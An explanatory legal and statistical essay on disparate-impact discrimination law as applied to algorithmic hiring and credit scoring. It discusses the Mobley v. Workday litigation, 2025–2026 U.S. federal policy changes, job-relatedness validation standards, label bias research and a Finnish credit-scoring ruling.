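The leading American case on automated hiring concerns Workday, a company that sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He sued Workday instead of the employers, and the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), the court could not tell "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was complaining about.

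Mobley's amended complaint was more successful than his first. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin accepted the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants as a specific practice. Workday objected that its tools varied with each customer's preferences. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged a common component, given that many employers across different industries had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had made the decision.

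Lin also held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. A company that sold a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it.

The evidence at this stage was weak by an auditor's standards. Comparing groups requires the rejection rate for each, and a hundred rejections of one man don't show how often the same tools reject younger or white applicants. But a complaint only has to be plausible, and Mobley could not have obtained those rates without Workday's data.

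The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join his age claim. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Lin treated the AI recommendation system as a single policy, even if its effects differed between employers. She also held that the claimants did not have to show they were qualified for the jobs, because qualification is not an element of a disparate impact claim.

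The judge left open what counts as a rejection. One Workday tool rates the match between an applicant's skills and the job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" rating could amount to denying a recommendation, but she told the parties to discuss whether any rating below "strong" would too. The answer could change the disparity, just as moving the threshold changes the ratios in the table.

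The latest ruling came on 22 June 2026. The court let claims under California law go ahead, along with a disability claim based on "proxy indicators" of illness (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, 2026). Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment as an example. On the disability claim, the judge decided only that the new allegations fell within the changes she had already permitted, and did not rule on whether the tools penalise illness. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the claimants did not have permission to add it. Workday says the claims are false and that its technology considers only job qualifications. No court has yet found that its tools have a disparate impact.

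### The federal retreat

In Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and told the Attorney General to start repealing the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars recipients of federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. The Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations in December 2025, with immediate effect. It could do this alone because the Supreme Court reads Title VI itself as forbidding only intentional discrimination, so the rules on unequal effects existed only in regulations. Private individuals had been unable to sue to enforce those rules since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

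Title VII's disparate-impact doctrine is harder to undo because it is in the statute, which the EEOC can decline to enforce but cannot repeal. In 2024 the EEOC supported Mobley in court, citing its own guidance on adverse impact in selection software. It later deleted that guidance (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). In July 2026 its Republican majority voted to propose ending the annual reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workforces (Fortune, 2026). In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

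The Uniform Guidelines may be rescinded too. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July 2026, though NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, expects little practical effect on private employers. Rescinding the Guidelines would leave the four-fifths rule without its official source, but the three statutory steps would remain.

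In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that disparate-impact liability under Title VII is unconstitutional in its existing form. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) point out that the opinion does not bind courts and cannot protect employers from private claims or state enforcement. Legal scholars see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

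Critics have long said that *Griggs* had little basis in the statute. Morenoff (2026) observes that the Court referred to only one provision of Title VII, in a footnote. That is a fair criticism of the 1971 opinion, but it matters less now that Congress has spelled out the doctrine. The constitutional objection is a more serious threat. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends the doctrine as one of the few existing tools for accountability in automated hiring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

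The Fair Housing Act has no equivalent of the 1991 text, but the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Act covers disparate impact, provided the claimant identifies a policy that causes the disparity. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed removing its disparate-impact regulation, but that would not overturn the Court's reading of the Act. Lenders have gained more from the federal retreat than housing providers have, because the 2026 credit rule narrowed the doctrine in lending.

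### State law

Some states have moved the other way. California's rules on automated decision systems in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They confirm that the state's ban on discrimination covers these systems, make an employer's bias testing relevant to its defence, and require employers to keep records for four years. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. They cover housing and lending as well as employment, and they address automated tools directly.

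As enacted in 2024, Colorado's statute on high-risk AI systems required their developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact, so prevention did not depend on people suing after a rejection. The legislature postponed the statute's start from February to June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it.

State law can also reach beyond a state's borders. Workday argued that California law did not protect people outside California who were applying for jobs outside the state. Maatman and colleagues explain that Judge Lin rejected that argument in the June 2026 ruling because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters.

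## What makes a feature job-related

A neutral feature with unequal effects is lawful under Title VII if the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Congress defined neither phrase, so courts and agencies have had to decide how much evidence an employer needs. Under the strictest readings, an employer needs statistical proof that a test measures something the job requires. The most lenient reading, under which only irrational or arbitrary requirements are unlawful, comes from *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law. Whether a skills test or a criminal record is a legally justified feature can therefore depend on which standard applies.

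### *Albemarle* and the demand for proof

In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court required an employer, Duke Power, to show that its tests were "related to job performance". The company had never studied whether they were, so the Court did not have to decide what a good study would look like.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court assessed a study of an employer's tests. A North Carolina paper mill required applicants for its skilled jobs to pass two general ability tests. Shortly before the trial, the mill hired a psychologist to compare current employees' test scores with their supervisors' opinions of their work. The supervisors considered employees in pairs and picked the one who did the better job. High scorers tended to get better ratings in some groups of jobs but not in others.

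The Court held that an employer must use professionally acceptable methods to show that a test is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior". The mill's study did not meet this standard. The supervisors had no common definition of good work, so nobody could tell what their rankings measured. Most of the jobs in the study were near the top of the mill's promotion ladders, although the mill also used the tests to fill lower jobs. The employees studied were experienced and white, while many applicants were inexperienced and not white. A developer who trains a model on appraisals of long-serving staff and sells it for entry-level recruitment repeats most of these mistakes.

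### Three kinds of validation

Psychologists use the word "validation" for collecting evidence that a selection method suits a job. The Uniform Guidelines, which also contain the four-fifths rule, accept three kinds of evidence:

- *Criterion validity*: data show that people who score higher on the test also do better on some measure of job performance, which psychologists call the criterion. An employer can test applicants and measure their work later, or test existing staff and compare the scores with their present work.
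- *Content validity*: the test is a representative sample of the job itself. An electrician might wire a circuit board while an examiner watches. The Guidelines do not accept this kind of evidence alone for tests of intelligence, aptitude or personality, because a question about number patterns is not a piece of anyone's job.
- *Construct validity*: the test measures a trait, such as spatial reasoning, that matters for performance. The employer has to show both that the test measures the trait and that the job depends on it.

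Of the electrician employer's seven inputs, the skills test is the best candidate for content validation. The employer would need criterion evidence to defend using a postcode, because it is neither a sample of electrical work nor a measure of a trait.

Machine-learning developers already produce something similar when they check a model's predictions against past cases kept out of training. Under the Guidelines, the employer should also analyse what the job involves, check that the performance measure is not unfair to any group and, if there is enough data, investigate whether scores predict performance equally well for different groups.

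### *Wards Cove* and the 1991 statute

The Supreme Court made the employer's defence easier in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries where most unskilled workers were nonwhite and most other workers were white. A challenged practice now had only to serve "in a significant way, the legitimate employment goals of the employer", and did not have to be essential. The employer had to produce some evidence for its justification, but the workers had to persuade the court that the justification failed. The Court still said an insubstantial justification would not be enough, because employers could then discriminate through requirements that only seemed neutral.

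Congress responded in 1991 by making the employer persuade the court. It also said it was codifying the concepts of business necessity and job-relatedness from *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. This left the standard uncertain, because those decisions had used different formulas. In *Griggs*, the Court required a "manifest relationship" between the requirement and the job. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a case about height and weight rules for prison guards, it said a practice must be necessary to safe and efficient job performance.

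One federal appeals court adopted a particularly strict reading in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999). Philadelphia's transit police required recruits to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which almost 60 per cent of male applicants but only 12 per cent of female applicants could do. The court held that a pass mark with such effects must reflect the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully, so showing that fitter officers do better was not enough. The transit authority eventually won because the trial judge found that the run met this standard, and the appeals court agreed in 2002.

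### Proportionate means in the UK and EU

The European test comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Weber von Hartz* (1986). A German department store gave part-time workers, most of them women, an occupational pension only if they had also worked full-time for at least 15 years. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse late-afternoon and Saturday shifts. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a rule must meet a real business need and be both appropriate and necessary for meeting it.

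The UK Supreme Court applied this test in *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012). Terence Homer, a former police officer who gave legal advice to police forces, was 61 when his employer made a law degree a condition of its highest pay grade. He could not have finished a degree part-time before the retirement age of 65. The court held that the rule disadvantaged people of his age and sent the question of justification back to the tribunal. Recruiting and keeping good staff was a legitimate aim, but the tribunal had to decide whether requiring a degree was a reasonably necessary way to achieve it, and whether the benefit outweighed the harm to people like Homer. A degree rule may be easier to justify for new recruits than for existing staff who already do the work well.

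Sargeant and Magnusson apply the test to predictive models by treating what the model predicts as an expression of the decision-maker's aim. For example, a lender that predicts default has the legitimate aim of getting its loans repaid. The model is the means, and its designers have to show that their choices were appropriate and necessary for that aim. A court may also consider whether the decision-maker could have achieved the aim without an algorithm.

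British tribunals have no equivalent of the Uniform Guidelines and can accept a justification without a formal validation study. In this respect the British test is easier for employers than the one in *Albemarle*. But a tribunal also weighs the employer's need against the harm to the disadvantaged group, so a practice that predicts performance can still fail.

### A test that correlates 0.25 with performance

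Suppose the electrician employer gives its skills test to 100 applicants, hires them all regardless of score, and a year later measures how often their work passes inspection. The correlation between test scores and inspection pass rates is 0.25. A correlation of 0 would mean that the scores have no straight-line relationship with pass rates, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they predict pass rates perfectly. Correlations around 0.25 are common in hiring research.

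If both measures follow bell curves, the best prediction for an individual is

predicted performance = 0.25 × test score,

with each counted in standard deviations from the average. An applicant one standard deviation above average has beaten 84 per cent of the others on the test, but her predicted performance is only a quarter of a standard deviation above average, or about the 60th percentile. The prediction is also very uncertain. The spread of actual performance among people with her score is

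√(1 − 0.25²) ≈ 0.97,

almost as wide as the spread among all applicants. The range that covers 95 per cent of people with her score runs from about the 5th percentile of performance to the 98th. If the employer picks two applicants at random, the one with the higher score will turn out to be the better electrician about 58 per cent of the time.

A test that predicts individual performance weakly is more useful to an employer that hires many people, because it can still improve the workforce as a whole. Of every 100 electricians the employer hires from the top half of scorers on this test, about 58 will be better than average, compared with 50 if it ignores the test.

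Whether the result is statistically significant depends on the size of the study. The usual calculation is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation and n the number of people. Values above about 2 meet the 5 per cent significance level that the Guidelines generally use. With 100 electricians t is about 2.6, but with 40 it would be 1.6, and the employer could not rule out chance. Most employers also have a harder task than this one, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Leaving out the low scorers usually makes the correlation look weaker than it is among all applicants.

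Suppose that men score half a standard deviation higher than women on average, and that the same equation predicts performance for both. If the pass mark is the men's average, 50 per cent of men and 31 per cent of women pass, a ratio of 0.62. But the expected gap in performance is only 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 standard deviations. If the employer could see performance in advance and set the cutoff at the men's average performance, 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women would pass, a ratio of 0.90. The test therefore excludes far more women than selection on actual performance would, even though it predicts performance equally well for both sexes.

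The standards would treat this test differently. They run roughly from strict to lenient:

| Standard | What must be shown | The electricians' test |
|---|---|---|
| *Lanning* | The pass mark reflects the minimum needed to do the job | The correlation is not enough; the employer must also justify the pass mark |
| *Albemarle* and the Guidelines | A sound study finds a significant link to important work behaviour | Likely to pass with 100 electricians, but not with 40 |
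| *Bilka* and *Homer* | The test meets a real need, is reasonably necessary, and its benefit outweighs the harm | Uncertain; a practical exercise that excluded fewer women could defeat it |
| *Wards Cove* | The employer produces evidence that the test significantly serves its goals; the claimant must refute it | Likely to pass |
| Office of Legal Counsel | The test is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose | Passes without a study |

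The Guidelines set no minimum correlation, but they subject a test to close review if it has a large adverse impact and is supported only by a weak correlation from a large study. An employer with 10,000 recruits could find a correlation of 0.03 statistically significant, though it would be almost useless for choosing between two people. The same caution applies to hiring models trained on large datasets, where trivial patterns can easily be statistically significant.

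### The Justice Department's argument

The Office of Legal Counsel wrote its opinion of 9 June 2026 for Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC. She had asked whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. The Office answered that they are not. Its argument has five steps:

1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. A neutral law is not unconstitutional merely because it affects one race more than another.
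2. The government may not discriminate by race, and it may not pressure private employers to do so.
3. Nearly every job requirement disadvantages some protected group. Employers who face liability for unequal results will therefore be tempted to choose people by race.
4. Liability based on unequal effects, without regard to the employer's likely intent, is therefore unconstitutional.
5. Title VII can be given a narrower meaning, on which unequal effects only help to expose likely intentional discrimination. Where a narrower reading avoids a constitutional conflict, the government has to adopt it.

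The Office's main example of this pressure is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled against the city without deciding whether disparate-impact law is constitutional. Justice Scalia, writing only for himself, warned that the Court would eventually have to decide that question. He also suggested that the doctrine might survive as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, an idea the Office adopts.

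The Office cites *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing case in which the Court warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. The Court also insisted on safeguards, including letting defendants explain the valid interests behind their policies. The Office treats these safeguards as constitutional limits on Title VII too.

The most recent precedent the opinion cites is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), which concerned a provision of the Voting Rights Act that bars certain discriminatory results. The Supreme Court held that this provision imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office reads Title VII the same way.

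It then sets three limits on disparate-impact claims. The first is that, to prove business necessity, an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Office supports this with older cases in which "necessary" meant no more than useful or convenient. It calls aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements "presumptively job-related".

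The claimant must also prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. Finally, the claimant must identify an alternative that causes less disparity and serves the employer equally well, including on cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The Justice Department said in a press release on the opinion that employers could use such tests and checks without fear that different outcomes between groups would alone violate Title VII. The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group quoted by Bloomberg Government, welcomed the opinion as clearing the way for "a true meritocracy".

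The Office of Legal Counsel also attacked the Uniform Guidelines themselves. It counted 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion study, 19 for content and 25 for construct, and argued that the typical employer cannot understand them. The Guidelines require no validation where a practice has no adverse impact, but the Office objected that an employer often cannot know this without first analysing its results by race. The cost of validation is a fair complaint, especially for small employers, but it does not remove the need for evidence, since *Albemarle* required proof without prescribing such a list.

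The opinion does not cover age. The Office notes that the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect classification, so disparate-impact claims by older workers raise different problems. The opinion's reasoning therefore does not apply to the nationwide age claim against Workday.

### Objections to the opinion

Former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their arguments, beginning with the text of the statute. The Office describes Title VII's prohibitions as based on motive, but the former officials point out that since 1964 the Act has also barred practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. The Office can reply by pointing to the words "because of" in that provision. The 1991 text is harder to answer because it makes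 an employer liable if its practice "causes a disparate impact" and the employer fails to prove its defence, without any reference to intent.

The presumption of job-relatedness is also hard to reconcile with the statute. In 1991 Congress gave employers the burden of showing that a practice is job-related "for the position in question". A general presumption in favour of SAT scores relieves them of much of that burden and applies regardless of the position. It favours employers more than *Wards Cove* did, since the Court there still required a practice to serve the employer's goals in a significant way. For alternative practices, Congress adopted the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The Office nonetheless cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective, including on cost, though four justices had taken the same view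 a year earlier.

*Griggs* is an obstacle to the Office's position because the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power despite the finding of no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its new tests. This is a reasonable reading of the history, but the Court did not decide the case on that ground. The Office's list of presumptively job-related practices includes both of Duke Power's requirements, the diploma and the aptitude tests.

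The former officials also object to how the Office uses later cases. No other justice joined Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, and the majority reconciled the two parts of Title VII by allowing an employer to take race-conscious action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. The Office is right that this left the constitutional question open. *Callais* concerned drawing electoral districts by race, which the former officials consider too different from hiring to justify narrowing Title VII.

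They also say that the Office offers no evidence that disparate-impact law pressures employers into decisions based on race. The employer in *Ricci* did react this way, but one case does not show how common the reaction is. An employer can also respond to a disparity by finding a better test, without choosing anyone by race. The constitutional argument depends heavily on how often employers respond in each way, which is an empirical question.

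The former officials fear that employers will use AI hiring tools without checking them against the requirements of the job. Burrows has separately warned that such tools can reject qualified people for reasons the employer cannot adequately explain. The Office's standard offers little protection against these problems, because employers can easily think of a plausible reason for using almost any input. An employer could say that people with employment gaps may have rusty skills, or that people who live far away may arrive late, without checking whether either is true of its own electricians.

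Because the opinion does not bind the courts, the law firm Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep following the established framework until Congress amends the statute or the Supreme Court revisits its precedents. Timing is another reason for caution, since Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, does not expect courts to hear many disputes over employers' present actions until after President Trump leaves office.

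### What the EEOC has rescinded

On 30 June, three weeks after the opinion, the EEOC voted to rescind its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which the Office had also called unlawful. Husch Blackwell notes that the Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary affirmative-action plans still stand. When the EEOC withdrew its criminal-records guidance in October, it said employers did not have to abandon lawful practices they had adopted in response to the guidance.

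OPM, the federal personnel agency, cited the Office's opinion when it removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules. But it kept its requirements that federal hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job. Federal agencies must therefore do more to justify a test than the Office would ask of a private employer.

The EEOC has moved more slowly on the Uniform Guidelines themselves. According to DirectEmployers (2026), the White House's regulatory office renewed approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping on 24 June, extending it until June 2029. The EEOC then announced plans to rescind both the record-keeping part and the interpretive part, which covers validation. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the interpretive part was due for a final rule in November 2026 and repeal in January 2027, while the record-keeping part first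 has to go through public comment. The Guidelines stay in force until a final rule takes effect, and the EEOC's plan would not change how other agencies interpret them.

Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the officially approved method of proving that a test is job-related, but employers would still have to prove it. Ogletree Deakins thinks courts may continue to find the Guidelines' validation principles persuasive and warns employers not to discard their validation studies. *Albemarle* would also remain binding, although the Court drew its standard for proving job-relatedness from earlier EEOC guidelines.

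## Whether predicting the outcome is enough

A validation study checks whether a test predicts how well people will do a job. Training a machine-learning model involves a similar check on every input, and features that don't improve predictions get little or no weight. Neither has to establish why a test or feature predicts the outcome. For example, hair length could help a lender predict default only because it correlates with sex, which correlates with income.

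American employment law often accepts a correlation without requiring an explanation for it. Under *Albemarle*, an employer can defend a test by showing that its results correlate significantly with important work behaviour. Other courts and scholars have asked for more, such as a plausible causal link between the feature and the outcome, an assessment of the individual rather than of people like them, or a target that is lawful and well measured.

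### The case for prediction alone

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision-makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike. Sometimes this means using a protected attribute. Women are less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime in future, so a risk score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Some American jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use sex-specific tools for that reason.

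Leaving out useful information can also hurt a protected group. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants by postcode alone, and Black applicants tend to live in postcodes with more defaults. The bank refuses Black applicants whose incomes and credit histories would have shown that they could repay. Comparing default rates would not reveal the problem, because Black and white applicants with the same score default equally often.

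The law generally does not accept predictive accuracy as a justification for using a protected attribute. Sex did predict longevity in *Manhart*, and the employer still lost. In a hiring example from Kleinberg and colleagues, women leave a firm more often than men on average, and an employer that prefers men for this reason penalises the women who would have stayed. US civil-rights law generally forbids such a policy even when it is profitable. The argument for relying on prediction is stronger for neutral features, because a lender that stops using a predictive one will refuse more people who would have repaid.

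### Causes and the true process

Sargeant and Magnusson ask whether a feature belongs to what they call the true data-generating process, the real mechanism by which people's circumstances, together with chance, produce the outcome. They write p(y | x_true) for a person's true probability of outcome y, given all the features that matter. A legitimate feature would be part of this process. A non-legitimate feature, xₙ, would not improve predictions for anyone who already knew the true features:

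p(y | x_true, xₙ) = p(y | x_true).

Hair length is their example. Suppose that default depends only on income, and that 20 per cent of low earners and 5 per cent of high earners default. If 60 per cent of long-haired applicants and 40 per cent of short-haired applicants are low earners, the default rates are

long hair: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%

short hair: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%.

Hair length would help a lender predict default if the lender didn't record income. Once the lender records income, hair length no longer improves the prediction, because low earners default at a rate of 20 per cent whatever their hair length.

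Even a lender that knew the true process could not be certain who would default, because people lose jobs and fall ill unexpectedly. Sargeant and Magnusson regard this uncertainty as a genuine underlying risk. They hold the modeller responsible for estimation error, the gap between the model's estimate and the true probability:

ε = p̂(y | x) − p(y | x_true).

If an applicant's true risk is 10 per cent and the model estimates it at 16 per cent, the error is 6 percentage points. Conditional estimation parity, an audit measure, compares such errors between groups.

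The definition of a non-legitimate feature excludes too much if applied strictly. Sargeant and Magnusson accept credit scores in lending, and postcodes as a stand-in for terrain in flood insurance. But an insurer that knew the terrain exactly wouldn't need the postcode, and a credit score mostly summarises past behaviour, so both features would fail the equation above. Hair length in the example also stands in for income, which is relevant, so it must differ from the accepted features only in degree. Sargeant and Magnusson sensibly recommend asking three questions that the definition doesn't answer: how strongly a feature depends on a protected attribute, how much it contributes to the prediction, and whether an equally predictive feature would reveal less about that attribute.

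### Assessing the individual

Any lender that uses a statistical model judges applicants by what other people did. It may refuse a careful borrower on a low income because other people on low incomes defaulted. The borrower may object to being judged this way, but a rule against all generalisation would ban credit scoring.

A narrower rule would require the inputs to describe the applicant's own conduct and circumstances. Income would pass, because it limits what the applicant can repay. The average credit record of people who share the applicant's first language does not affect the applicant's finances in a comparable way. So even this rule relies on some judgement about causes.

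### Choosing and measuring the target

A feature is relevant only to a particular outcome, so someone has to choose the outcome first. Kleinberg and colleagues ask how an employer should define a cashier's output, which could be how often the till balances, punctuality, total sales, or whether customers come back. Models trained on these targets may rank the same applicants differently. Developers at least have to choose a target explicitly, whereas a manager looking for "good workers" may never have decided what that means.

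Developers often can't observe the outcome they care about, so they train on a recorded substitute, such as arrests instead of crimes. Statisticians call the error in the substitute "label bias". *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that label bias undermines the common advice to give a model all available data. The advice is sound if the substitute differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the features. If the errors are systematic, an extra feature can improve predictions of the substitute but worsen predictions of the true outcome.

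Suppose the police make an arrest for one offence in two in a heavily policed district and one in ten elsewhere, and that where people live does not affect how often they offend. Two people have two past arrests each. If each person's future offending falls halfway between their own past level and an average of ten offences, the forecasts are:

| District | Past arrests | Estimated past offences | Expected future offences | Expected future arrests |
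|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Lightly policed | 2 | 20 | 15 | 1.5 |

A model trained on arrests would correctly rank the person in the heavily policed district as more likely to be arrested. A judge who treated its score as a measure of danger would detain the wrong person.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for such cases. Write Y for the true outcome, Y′ for the recorded one, Z for the feature in question and X for the other features. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, developers should leave Z out when

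Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

In the example, among people with the same number of past arrests, those who are policed more heavily have more future arrests but offend less. Developers can calculate the covariance with future arrests from their data, but they have to assume the sign of the covariance with future offending because nobody recorded offending. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues combined 25,918 real felony cases with simulated offending, adding location helped or harmed the model depending on how they assumed neighbourhood and crime were related.

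Health data allowed a better test because they included a measure of need. Some American health systems use predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care, although white patients tend to cost more than equally sick Black patients. Using a synthetic copy of real patient data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs. One used only current health, while the other also used demographics and past costs. At every programme size they tried, the model using only current health selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

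Sargeant and Magnusson propose a formal check on the target. For each person, they measure the distance between the probability of the recorded outcome, ỹ, and the probability of the true outcome, y:

γ = ‖p(ỹ | x_true) − p(y | x_true)‖.

If the average γ differs between protected groups with the same legitimate features, the target is suspect. But γ is a distance, so an auditor would also need to know the direction of the error. Suppose supervisors' ratings make good performance look 10 percentage points more likely than it is for men and 10 points less likely than it is for women. Then γ is the same for both groups, and the check doesn't reveal the bias.

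Restricting a model to legitimate features can limit the damage from a biased target. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, then created biased versions by raising men's scores and lowering women's. Models trained on general-purpose numerical summaries of the application documents reproduced the bias, and when it was greatest, they ranked almost no women in the top fifth. Other models were restricted to 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular subjects and the strength of references. These models predicted the biased scores less accurately but the original scores more accurately, and the share of women in the top fifth stayed stable.

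The experiment suited the restricted models because the officers had scored applicants largely on the criteria those models used. A model can also give a legitimate feature the wrong weight. Isley and colleagues point out that if women are more likely than men to have done public service, a model trained on scores biased against women may undervalue public service.

### Objections to the causal test

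Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge that nobody observes the true data-generating process. A developer can test whether hair length improves predictions given the recorded features, but those features never include everything that affects the outcome. Hair length might therefore improve a real model, and a lender could say that it stands for some unrecorded cause. Sargeant and Magnusson reply that courts already reason about hypothetical alternatives when they decide whether a practice was necessary, and can reason about the true process in a similar way. That is a fair description of what judges do, but it means the result may depend on which side bears the burden of proof.

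A feature can also be both a cause of the outcome and a result of past discrimination. Low income makes default more likely even if the applicant's income is low because an employer underpaid her for being a woman. A lender that uses income then carries the effects of pay discrimination into its credit decisions.

Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss this problem in criminal justice. In data from Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants for violent offences. They accept that past social and economic discrimination partly causes differences in reoffending, but argue that this does not make an estimate of someone's present risk inaccurate. In their view, policymakers may try to narrow the gap, but it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for detecting it.

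This answers the charge of inaccuracy, but an accurate criterion can still be unlawful. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a shop that hires only people tall enough to reach its high shelves. Women are shorter on average, so the rule could be indirect discrimination if, say, a stepladder would let shorter people reach the shelves. A lender's use of income likewise needs more than accuracy to be justified, though income is much easier to justify than most features because it bears so directly on repayment.

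### The Finnish credit case

The Finnish tribunal's decision shows that a legal body can accept the outcome a lender wants to predict but reject the features used to predict it. In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused to finance a man's online purchase of building materials. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he was in his thirties, spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated area. He had no payment defaults in the company's records or the credit register. The company relied on a score from an outside provider, which awarded points according to how common poor credit records were in the groups he belonged to.

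Finnish law allows different treatment if it is based on legislation, has an acceptable aim and uses proportionate means. The tribunal accepted that lending is a business run for profit and that checking creditworthiness is a lawful aim. But it held that creditworthiness means "an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets", and that a lender may not base a decision solely on statistics about other people. A British court would not have considered the lender's aim when assessing its use of gender, because direct sex discrimination has no such defence.

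The tribunal then examined the inputs:

| Input | Use in the scoring | Tribunal's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Contributed to the score | Unjustified here, but might be acceptable for young people with little credit history |
| First language | Finnish speakers got fewer points than Swedish speakers | In practice it separates people on ethnic lines, without a compelling justification |
| Place of residence | Rural applicants did worse than urban ones | No evidence that data about an area show whether a particular resident can repay |
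| Gender | Men got fewer points than women | EU law bars its use as an actuarial factor in financial services |
| Income, debts, assets, employment | The lender never asked | These would have helped it assess this applicant's ability to repay |

Gender is the clearest example of a feature that predicts default but is unlawful to use, since men did default more often. Sargeant and Magnusson infer that the tribunal thought gender should not be part of the true process. That wording is awkward, because a legal ban can't change what causes default. Their two-part test, whether a feature is relevant to repayment and whether the law permits its use, explains the result better.

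The applicant would have received the credit if he had been a Swedish speaker. Unlike the British Equality Act, Finland's Non-Discrimination Act names language as a protected ground, and it protects speakers of the majority language too. According to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, said the case showed that anybody can suffer discrimination.

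Accounts of the ruling on residence differ. AlgorithmWatch describes the tribunal as saying that nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from where they live, even with statistical methods. Sargeant and Magnusson say the lender had no evidence linking residence to repayment, which would mean that another lender with better data could still use it. They also say the rejected inputs either lacked a demonstrable causal link to repayment or were expressly prohibited. But the tribunal mostly discusses assessing the individual, which a lender could do without proving what causes default. AlgorithmWatch adds that a lender may still calculate a group-based score, as long as it doesn't base the decision solely on that score.

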